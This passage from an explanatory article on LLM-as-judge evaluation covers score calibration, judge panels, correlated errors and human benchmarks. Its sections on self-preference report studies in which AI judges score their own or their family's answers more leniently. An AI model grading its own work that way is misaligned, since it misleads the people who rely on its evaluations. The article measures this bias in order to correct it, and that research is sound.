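Matching percentiles, which testing specialists call equipercentile equating, uses the whole distribution of scores. It finds the share of anchor items that the judge scored at s or lower, then takes the lowest human score that covers at least the same share. If F(J) and F(H) are the functions that give these shares for the judge and for people, then

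converted score = F(H)⁻¹(F(J)(s))

Suppose the shop's experts and a judge both score 100 replies from 1 to 10. The experts average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The judge averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its scores are higher on average and less spread out. The judge then gives a new reply a 9.

Adding the constant, −1.5, gives 7.5. The 9 is 1.5 of the judge's standard deviations above its average, so matching mean and spread gives 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9. For the percentile method, say the judge scored 96 of the 100 replies at 9 or lower, while the experts scored 71 at 7 or lower and 97 at 8 or lower. The lowest expert score that covers 96 replies is 8. The table adds a reply to which the judge gave a 6, assuming that the judge scored 14 replies at 6 or lower and the experts scored 7 at 2 or lower and 15 at 3 or lower:

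| Conversion | Judge's 9 becomes | Judge's 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Matching mean and spread | 9 | 3 |
| Matching percentiles | 8 | 3 |

The constant works badly at both ends of the scale because this judge overrates weak replies by about 3 points and strong ones by hardly anything. Subtracting 1.5 from every score corrects the average but leaves weak replies too high and strong replies too low. If the pass mark is 4, the reply with a converted score of 4.5 passes, though the experts would probably give it a 3.

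Sunkavalli looked for this pattern in the essay scores. On ENEM, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest. Much of this difference would appear even if the judges were equally severe on all essays. Some essays are in the bottom fifth only because their human grader was unusually harsh that day, and any other grader would probably score them higher.

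The ASAP essays allow a better test because one person's scores can be used to sort the essays and another's to measure the judges' error, so a chance error in the first person's score doesn't affect the comparison. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges still grew stricter as the essays got better. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. The shop would have to check its own anchor set, for example by plotting the judge's error against the experts' scores from a second reading.

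### How much error remains

To test the conversions, Sunkavalli fitted them on a small number of ENEM essays with human scores and applied them to 400 others, repeating this 200 times with different essays. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), averaged over the judges:

| Conversion | Essays used to fit it | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
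| None | – | 191 |
| Constant | 10 | 167 |
| Constant | 30 | 162 |
| Constant | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays bring most of the improvement. After that, more labels barely help, and no method gets anywhere near zero.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for percentiles to overfitting, meaning that the method followed accidents of the 100 essays. A little algebra suggests another reason. If converted scores have the same average and spread as the human scores, and their correlation with them is r, the typical error is

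S(H) × √(2 × (1 − r))

The straight line with the smallest error doesn't match the human spread. It pulls every score towards the average, using a slope of r × S(H) / S(J), and its typical error is

S(H) × √(1 − r²)

The human ENEM scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' average correlation with them was about 0.515. With these values, the formulas give 177 and 154, almost exactly the errors in the table, so there is little left for overfitting to explain. The match also suggests that the straight line in this experiment was a regression line rather than the mean-and-spread conversion.

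Matching the spread or the percentiles is better for comparing judges or estimating how many essays pass, because it gives a realistic number of very high and very low scores. Regression is better for scoring individual essays, because it gives the best guess for each one, but it produces few extreme scores. If the shop's judge had a correlation of 0.6 with the experts, regression would turn its 9 into 7.8 and its 6 into 4.2.

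The remaining errors are serious when scores are used to pass or fail essays. Sunkavalli set a pass line at 600 points and tested Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges. Before correction, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed another 1%, using human decisions as the reference. Passing every essay would have caused fewer errors, at most 44%. Adding a constant to Nova Lite's scores reduced wrongly failed essays to 10% of the total but raised wrongly passed ones to 16%. This removed the bias towards failing essays, but 26% of decisions were still wrong. The straight line did no better, and percentile matching left 28% wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make such decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

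None of the three conversions can fix this, because they all keep the judge's order. Suppose the experts pass reply A and fail reply B, but the judge gives A a 6 and B an 8. A conversion that keeps the order can change both scores or make them equal, but it can't put A above B. Wherever the shop sets the passing score, it will pass both replies, fail both, or pass only B, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

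In the ENEM data, differences in the judges' overall severity made up 16.7% of the variation in scores, and disagreements between judges about particular essays made up another 14.3%. Shifting each judge's scores by a constant removes the severity differences but not these disagreements.

### How many labels a conversion needs

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ready-made set of 32 anchor items for putting new judges on the same scale as earlier ones. The study uses CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers, who afterwards answered questions about how well the conversation had gone. Four open models scored the conversations from 0 to 10. The anchor set needs no new human labels, but a new judge has to process about 18 hours of conversation.

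They measured success by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Without conversion, the distance between a judge's scores and the human ones averaged about 0.70. Matching mean and spread reduced it as follows:

| Anchor items | Chosen at random | Chosen to work well for other judges |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
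| 32 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Choosing the items carefully matters most when there are few. A constant fitted on eight random items gave a distance of 0.79, which was worse than no conversion. Züfle and colleagues chose 32 items as a compromise, and recommend matching mean and spread because anyone can calculate it directly.

They then applied the same conversion to 200 phone calls in which a person called one of four AI agents or a human agent about flight bookings. Although the conversion had never been fitted to such calls, the average distance between the judges' overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. The judges now used the same scale but were still poor at telling good calls from bad. People who compared two calls agreed 84% of the time about which agent had done the task better. Always choosing the shorter call was right 65% of the time, and no judge was right more often.

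*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of converting judges' scores to the human scale. It used five collections of human ratings, all on five-point scales, and judges that included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. The paper's own method, a form of percentile matching that updates after each new label, reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and brought the distribution of scores closer to the human one than any other kind of method did. On individual scores, it was about as accurate as regression (an error of 0.55) and a method that averages the human scores of the most similarly scored anchors (0.52). Conversion left the rank correlation with human ratings unchanged at 0.494.

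Subasic and colleagues also tested when to stop collecting labels. Stopping at 200 typically left the error 5 to 6% above the lowest the same method reached, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. Both of these simple rules did better than five designed to detect when the error had stopped falling. These label counts are higher than the 32 reported by Züfle and colleagues partly because percentile matching has to estimate a whole distribution, while the mean-and-spread method estimates only two numbers for each grader.

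On BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric, no conversion came within 5% of the researchers' target error, however many labels it used. A judge can be strict under one rubric and lenient under another, and a single conversion averages over both. The shop would likewise need separate anchors for complaints and for product descriptions.

With a uniform rubric, conversion can make a cheap judge nearly as useful as an expensive one. Before conversion, GPT-OSS 20B had a larger average error than GPT-5. Afterwards, their average errors differed by only 0.02 points. This doesn't hold for every small model, since the gap between Qwen3.5 2B and GPT-5 more than doubled after conversion.

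### Judges that favour their own family

All these conversions treat two replies with the same score alike, whoever wrote them. They therefore can't correct self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. In a simple form,

score = quality + judge's leniency + bonus if the judge and the writer are related

Adding a constant can cancel the leniency, because the leniency affects every text. Subtracting the bonus from every score would be unfair to the texts that didn't receive it.

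The results of *ComplexIF* show how to separate a judge's general leniency from its leniency toward its own responses. Averaged over 14 models, GPT-OSS 120B passed 3.8 percentage points fewer responses than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it passed 0.5 points more of GPT-OSS's own responses. Compared with GPT-5.5, it passed 3.1 points more responses on average and 5.2 points more of its own. GPT-OSS was therefore 2 to 4 points more lenient on its own responses than its average leniency would predict. This is one model on one benchmark, and the difference could be chance.

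A larger experiment found the same tendency in all eight of its judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that doctors had asked a medical search service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and each of the eight then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

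rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means a judge placed its own answer higher than the others did. Since all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not raise a model's number. The average was 1.22 places, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This slightly overstates the effect, because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up and so pushes the rest down. If all eight do this equally, an average of 1.22 means a judge lifts its own answer about 1.07 places above where a neutral judge would put it.

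GPT-5.6 Terra's grades show why severity and self-preference need separate measurements. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher than the others did and above 94% of the competing answers. It probably grades all answers strictly, but its own less strictly. Adding a constant to all its scores would offset the strictness without removing the self-preference.

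The judges favoured their own answers whether or not the answers were labelled with the model that wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues added these labels, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have ranked their own answers more accurately than the others did. That can't be true of all eight, since each ranked its own answer higher than the rest did.

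Judges may simply prefer text that they find predictable. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four older open families, in which models chose between pairs of answers. No judge graded its own answers, only those of another model in its family. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting ties as half:

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
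|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each family did 3 to 8 percentage points better with its own judge than with the other judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have missed this for Yi. The Yi judge's support was 49.7% for Yi's answers and averaged 50.1% for the other families' answers, but the other judges rated Yi's answers the worst, so 49.7% looks generous by comparison. The same comparison between families makes the Qwen judge seem heavily biased, mostly because Qwen's answers were good.

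To test whether predictability explains the family effect, Awuni and colleagues calculated how probable the judge found each answer's text. Words written by models in the judge's own family were, on average, about twice as probable as words from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the effect, because predictable text may also be better in ways the researchers didn't measure. However, adjusting for which answer human graders preferred didn't shrink the effect.

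A judge's general leniency can look like self-preference. Keeman and Keeman report that Gemini scored its own messages 0.99 points above the average of the other two judges, and they call this gap self-preference. But going by their averages, Gemini also scored other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, which leaves a little over 0.4 points specific to its own messages.

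The same arithmetic changes the result for Claude. Keeman and Keeman found no favouritism because Claude scored its own messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. But it scored the other companies' messages about 0.89 points lower than the other judges did, so it graded its own nearly 0.8 points more leniently. This difference may not be favouritism, because if Claude's messages were the best, all three judges may have scored them near the top of the scale, where a strict judge's scores differ less from the others'.

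Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are narrow. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, which made the judges' errors unambiguous. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written the answer themselves. On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

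Not every study finds that judges favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for answers from three model families, after removing differences in difficulty and quality. The remaining preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any family, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Legal Research Bench* also reports no leniency within families, because each judge agreed least with experts about its own provider's models. That argument fails, because a judge that wrongly passed answers from its own provider's models would also agree less with experts about them. Settling the question requires knowing whether the judge's extra mistakes were passes or failures.

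### When the judge decides the winner

Self-preference matters most when the compared models are close in quality. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, had four judges score 104 pieces of banking work, such as tables of bond terms and company profiles, by four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked Sonnet first, GPT-5.5 ranked itself first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first. All four judges ranked Llama 3.3 last, about a point behind on a five-point scale.

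GPT-5.5 was also the stricter judge, scoring 0.3 to 1.1 points below Sonnet. Correcting for that would bring their scores closer, but each judge would still rank a different model first. Across 20 combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between GPT-5.5's scores and Gemini's was only 0.03. None of the four models tested was Google's, so Gemini could not have favoured its own family, though Ahuja takes the low correlation as a sign of family bias. Much of the disagreement may come from different criteria for good work. There were no human scores to compare the judges against, and the top three models' averages were within 0.22 points of one another, so this evidence gives a bank no good reason to prefer any one of the three.

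The makeup of a panel can change results in the same way. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, panels with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes came from unstable judging rather than family ties, since judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

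Scores again depend on the judges' severity if judges are barred from grading their own provider's models, as in the Arabic benchmark. The rule is meant to make the comparison fair, but it gives each model a different set of judges. The averages from Keeman and Keeman illustrate the problem. If all three companies' messages were equally good and no judge graded its own company's, Google's model would lose the most lenient judge and average 3.86. Anthropic's would lose the strictest and average 4.31, almost half a point higher.

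The evaluator therefore has to put the judges on one scale before leaving any of them out, using anchor texts written by people or by models unrelated to any judge. Otherwise the anchor scores will include the same favouritism, and the conversion will correct for it as if it were leniency. If the related judge is the only one the evaluator can use, people need to label a sample from each model under comparison. The evaluator can then fit a separate constant for each pairing of judge and writer. This removes the average bonus as well as the average leniency, but people have to label a new sample for every model added to the comparison.

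## If the judges agree with one another, are they right?

Suppose the shop's five judges grade this reply to the customer with the cracked kettle: "We're so sorry! Your replacement is already on its way and will reach you before Saturday." All five pass it because it apologises, answers the question and gives a date. The shop's experts fail it because the shop sends replacements only after approving a photo, and this customer hasn't uploaded one. If the judges' instructions don't mention that rule, a sixth judge will probably pass the reply too.

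Judges can share an error because they all lack the same fact, as here, or read an unclear word the same way. They may also reward the same surface features, such as polish and a confident tone, since companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. Agreement shows that the judges share a standard, but checking whether people hold it too requires human verdicts.

### What averaging removes

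Part of a judge's error is its own, and part is common to the whole panel. Averaging shrinks the first part, because judges that err in different directions cancel out, but it leaves the common part untouched. For judges of similar quality, the effect is

panel's correlation with people = r / √(a + (1 − a) / k)

where r is one judge's correlation with people, a is the correlation between two judges, and k is the number of judges.

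Suppose each judge's scores have a correlation of r = 0.5 with the experts' scores. If the correlation between any two judges is a = 0.3, the average of nine judges' scores has a correlation of 0.81 with the experts'. If a is 0.8, that figure is only 0.55, barely above a single judge's 0.5. As more judges are added, the correlation approaches r / √a, so among judges that are equally good individually, those that agree less with one another make a better panel.

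If nine judges are each right on 70% of pass-or-fail items and err independently, their majority vote is right on 90%. If they all err on the same items, the majority vote is right on 70%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three collections. In two collections, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they picked the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

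| Collection | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |

The last column is k / (1 + (k − 1) × c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI, c was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges with the same average correlation would have been equivalent to nearly 2.

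The panel still beat its average member by about 4.5 points on MNLI, and nobody can identify the best judge without labels. A panel therefore offers some protection against picking a bad judge, though it won't come close to the accuracy that a panel of independent judges would reach.

Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. The nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. With independent errors, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the 29 may be defensible, because the most common human label isn't always the only reasonable one. But the judges' errors also overlapped on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label.

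Using judges from different providers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different providers. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Yang and colleagues tested juries on choosing between two answers and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up only of Qwen 3 and 0.66 to 0.71 in MiniMax juries. They also found that mixing families did not make the errors independent.

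Kohli's tasks have short, fixed answers, and judges might disagree more when grading a long text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer models on rubrics. Three of their judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A fourth, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from how often they gave that answer elsewhere. Taking the median of the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than the best single judge.

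The four judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven collections with graded levels. For English learners' essays, the average kappa (a version that counts near misses as partial agreement) was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people.

Even two perfect judges would agree with each other more than with human labels, because the labels contain errors. A gap of this kind therefore doesn't by itself prove that the judges share a mistaken standard. The gap can also widen if the judges all grade more harshly than people do. People placed 36% of the essay scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models each placed at most 4% there. To interpret the gap, an evaluator also needs to know how much people agree with one another.

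### Matters of taste and matters of fact

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reports all three kinds of agreement. Five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had scored each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two individual graders:

| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
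|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Absence of invented content | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two criteria, model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% and 66% as much as two people did. On task quality, which asks whether the answer met requirements that a grader can check, a judge and a person agreed 88% as much as two people did.

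Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the gap between judges and people is wider on subjective criteria than on checkable ones. But they base this on only one checkable criterion, and their division is questionable, because whether an answer invents content, which they class as subjective, also seems to be a matter of fact. The gap may instead depend on whether the judge has what it needs to check the answer. It also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

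They also tested whether a larger panel would close the gap, by comparing judges, and one person at a time, with the average score of two other people. Their results are angles, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. In the table, the two "unlimited" columns come from applying r / √a to the judges and to the people:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person | Unlimited people |
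|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Absence of invented content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

So averaging helps a good deal. A large panel of these judges would do about as well as one person on the first two criteria, and better on task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate instead that no panel of such judges, however large, would match one person on the first two. But they assume that each added judge improves the result by a fixed fraction of the previous judge's improvement, and in the formula the improvements shrink more slowly than that.

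On acceptable language, averaging an unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.42, while averaging an unlimited number of people would reach 0.72. Most of that difference comes from whatever the judges share with one another but not with people, which averaging can't remove.

### What human-rated demonstrations repaired

Mukherjee and colleagues then tried to make model judges score answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam more as people do. At first, the scores from three open models had an average correlation of only 0.081 with the human scores and varied about a third as much. Adding graded examples to the prompt doubled the spread and raised the correlation to 0.122. Training the models on human scores brought the spread up to the human level but raised the correlation only to 0.129.

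The best result was 0.184, from Sarvam-M, which the researchers trained on human scores and then gave human-rated examples when it graded. Only this method and a similar one, which put the examples into the training prompts, improved results on all four criteria (clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness). GPT-5.5, without the training or the examples, reached 0.123.

Even a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the human scores. The examples and the training corrected the spread of the judges' scores much more than they changed which answers the judges preferred. The researchers calculated that at most 3.5% of the change in any judge's scores was toward the human scores.

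The gain from demonstrations is also uncertain. The researchers tried those two methods only on Sarvam-M, while the starting figure of 0.081 is an average over three models, so Sarvam-M may have started higher. The medical data don't record which person gave which score, so nobody can calculate how well people agreed. If they agreed poorly, no judge could have done much better.

### Making judges agree without human labels

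If a panel disagrees about a criterion, the criterion's wording may be unclear, and a model could rewrite it without help from people. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Their panel had three judges from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google. They used three collections with existing human labels: SummEval (summaries of news articles), a set of HealthBench verdicts, and USR (replies in conversations).

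An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the summary and conversation rubrics into smaller criteria. HealthBench already had separate criteria. The five judges then marked a development set against every criterion, and Han and Kim counted how often each of the ten pairs of judges disagreed. The editor rewrote the criteria that drew the most disagreement, up to five per rubric and never more than half of a rubric's criteria. Where possible, it also attached up to two pairs of examples, each with one output that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed.

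Reference examples labeled by the judges themselves can show a judge how the rest of the panel grades, but they can't correct a mistake that the whole panel makes.

For comparison, the editor rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. This control matters because any rewriting might raise agreement. The table shows the change from the original rubric to the one with contested criteria rewritten, with 95% intervals:

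| Collection | Change in alpha between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column uses Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR. Only the rise in alpha on SummEval met the standard Han and Kim set in advance, which was a change of at least 0.05 with an interval that excludes zero. The fall on HealthBench was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

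On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria also raised alpha by 0.074 more than rewriting the others did, so disagreement between judges helps locate wording that they read differently. But the editor could not know which reading the human graders held. Suppose the shop's judges disagreed about whether an estimate counts as a delivery date. An editor could rule that it does, and the judges would then agree, but they would all be wrong if the experts want an actual date.

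Rewriting the uncontested criteria led to slightly higher agreement with people on all three collections, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, and using human labels or the original grading instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

HealthBench was a weak test of the method because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria, covering 15% of the items, and none of the five had suitable examples. The SummEval result doesn't rule out a small benefit either, since its interval includes gains of up to 0.021 in tau.

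Han and Kim also compared agreement within one provider and across providers. On SummEval, kappa averaged 0.71 among the three Claude judges and 0.58 among three small judges from different providers. The figures were 0.41 and 0.38 on HealthBench, and 0.70 and 0.64 on USR. These differences may have little to do with the provider, because the Claude group included larger models and Claude Haiku 4.5 belonged to both groups.

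In their preliminary checks, judges from two providers agreed on a plainly wrong verdict. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. The researchers wrote a bad answer made up entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the answer failed the first step, but then returned "true", adding that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer, without an explanation. The criterion's negative wording probably caused Haiku's error, and an evaluator who compared only the two verdicts would have seen agreement. Running a few answers with obvious verdicts through every criterion would catch this kind of mistake.

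### Agreement about models and agreement about answers

Judges can agree almost perfectly about which models write best while agreeing much less about individual texts. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models had written for 100 tasks, at 11 temperature settings. When they averaged each model's scores, the rank correlation between two judges was 0.99. For individual texts by the same model, the correlation averaged 0.72, and a measure that also counts differences in how severely the judges score was 0.67.

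Much of this gap arises because averaging over 100 tasks removes most of the noise and because the 32 models differed widely in quality. Raw models, trained only to continue text, averaged as low as 1.2 out of 10, while reasoning models averaged up to 7.8. Almost any sensible judge would rank such different models in the same order. The 0.99 therefore supports using judges to separate very different models, but not to decide which of one model's replies to send.

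The judges agreed least about the best writing. For texts by DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, the correlation between judges was 0.62. Song and colleagues think that judges rely on superficial features when good texts are hard to tell apart. Good texts may also differ less in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the judges were just as careful.

The judges' shared rubric contributed a lot to their agreement. In a smaller test on texts by two models, each judge wrote its own rubric, and the average correlation was 0.24. When the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), it rose to 0.62, although each still wrote its own criteria under them. Judges with separate rubrics may measure different things, which would explain the lower correlation. High agreement under a shared rubric is therefore weak evidence that the rubric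 measures the right things.

One task asked for a presentation to investors in a Chinese education company. The presentation forecast rapid growth from for-profit school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, and both praised how professional it looked. The researchers then had each judge write down background knowledge on the subject before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges now agreed less, but two of the three gave scores that were more useful to an investor.

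With this method, agreement fell on average across the texts Song and colleagues tested. They interpret the fall as evidence that the earlier agreement was shallow, but they had no human scores to check this against. Longer instructions and separate rubrics could also have made the judges noisier. The tutoring example is more convincing because anyone can check the law.

### When unanimity was a good sign

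The best evidence for trusting unanimous judges comes from Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*. Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience and three model judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) checked reports against yes-or-no criteria. Each group gave three verdicts on each of 4,052 items. Both groups were unanimous on 2,867 items, and they gave the same verdict on 2,829 of those, or 98.7%. The average kappa between a judge and an analyst was 0.69, higher than the 0.62 between two analysts.

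The 98.7% covers only items on which the analysts were unanimous. The judges were also unanimous on 569 items that divided the analysts. A user of the panel can't know which items those are, so it is more useful to know how often unanimous judges contradict the analysts' majority. Based on the published totals, that rate is between 1% and 11%. If contradictions were as common on those 569 items as on the ones where the judges disagreed, the rate would be about 6%.

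That is still a good result, and it fits the finding that judges are closer to people on criteria they can check. Models had written the criteria from the reports, each for one question, and a grader only had to answer yes or no. The analysts' own kappa shows that applying these criteria was still not trivial.

Luan and colleagues used this result to justify choosing criteria without experts. They kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on it for all ten reports on a question, which left 3,687 of 14,450 criteria. They then removed those that gave every report the same majority verdict, leaving 2,600. This strict filter makes the grades repeatable, but it may remove proportionally more of the criteria about insight, which an investor might care about most. When one judge repeated its grading, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following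 instructions.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use a softer filter. For each criterion, they calculate

(items on which all judges agree + 1) / (all items + 2)

and drop the criterion if the result is below a threshold, the strictest being 0.80. If the judges agree on 9 of 10 items, the score is 0.83 and the criterion stays. If they agree on 8, it is 0.75 and the criterion goes. On a set of legal tasks with human labels, this raised kappa between the panel's majority and people from 0.604 to 0.743.

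Dropping contested criteria brought the panel's verdicts closer to people's, which Han and Kim's rewriting did not. The two results are compatible because rewriting forces a single reading onto a difficult criterion, while dropping it removes the difficult cases from the calculation. The judges don't become any better at grading the remaining criteria, and somebody still has to grade the dropped ones if they matter.

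Agreement among the judges also poorly predicted which legal criteria they would get right, with a correlation of 0.127. The judges answered "yes" for 56 to 63% of items, compared with 47% for people. Chen and colleagues say the filter doesn't fully remove this difference. On financial tasks, kappa rose to 0.97, but the labels there came from language models, so that figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

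A third approach uses human scores to decide which judges to trust on each item. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, started with ten judges. For each judge and criterion, they trained a small program to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as the text's length, reading difficulty and topic. For each new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Its scores for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents correlated better with human scores than those of any single judge or fixed panel. It worked best with about five to eight judges per text.

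This method can improve on weighting each judge by its overall accuracy, which closed less than 1% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent voting on MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on only 51 of those 1,000 items, so choosing the right judge for each item could have given almost 95% accuracy. But the predictor has to learn from human labels which judge to believe, and no choice of jury can help when every judge is wrong.

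### Which human benchmark?

So far "right" has meant agreement with people. When people disagree, the result depends on how the evaluator combines their scores. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake in which researchers measure how well a judge agrees with the median of several people's scores, then compare that with how well individual people agree with one another. This favors the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's score.

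A fairer method takes one person out of the group and compares that person's scores with the median of the others, repeating this for each person. He and colleagues applied it to earlier studies of judges in software engineering. One study had asked students how readable pieces of code were, and another had rated the notes that programmers attach to changes in their code. The table gives alpha:

| What the graders rated | Judge and median | Two or more individual people | One person and median of the others |
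|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether a note says why the code changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Whether a note says what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

In the first two rows, the judge seems to do better than people until the comparison is fair. (With 124 pieces of code, the people's lead on readability could still be chance.)

Judges also tend to look better than people on the items that people dispute most, but this isn't evidence that they understand difficult cases better. On the summaries of code whose content divided people most, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while people's agreement with one another was close to zero. Researchers had picked those items because these people disagreed, so low agreement among them was guaranteed. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two people's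 ratings to pick the disputed items, that person showed a similar advantage.

Newer models did not change the overall result. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each had higher agreement with the median than the original study's best judge in at most four of nine comparisons. Two multi-agent systems matched people on readability, but one of them, SE-Jury, had negative agreement with people on how concise a summary was.

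Comparing a judge with a person left out of the group tests whether the judge could take that person's place, not whether the group is right. If the shop's experts all agree about a reply and the judge differs, the judge is probably wrong. When the experts disagree with one another, the shop has to decide what it wants before it can call any judge wrong.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard for a judge to grade because nobody can check the outcome when the proposal is written. Several 2026 benchmarks test this kind of judgement, including *rTaste* and an earlier benchmark it cites, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026). *TASTE* appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog.

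TASTE measures how often models agree with experts about which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the model was clearly worse than people but perhaps no better than guessing. A model that guessed would match at least 55 of the 92 labels (60%) about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such models would do so about a third of the time.

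The test doesn't show why the best model did worse than people. It may judge proposals by different criteria than the experts do, or the differences between the proposals may be too small for it to detect.

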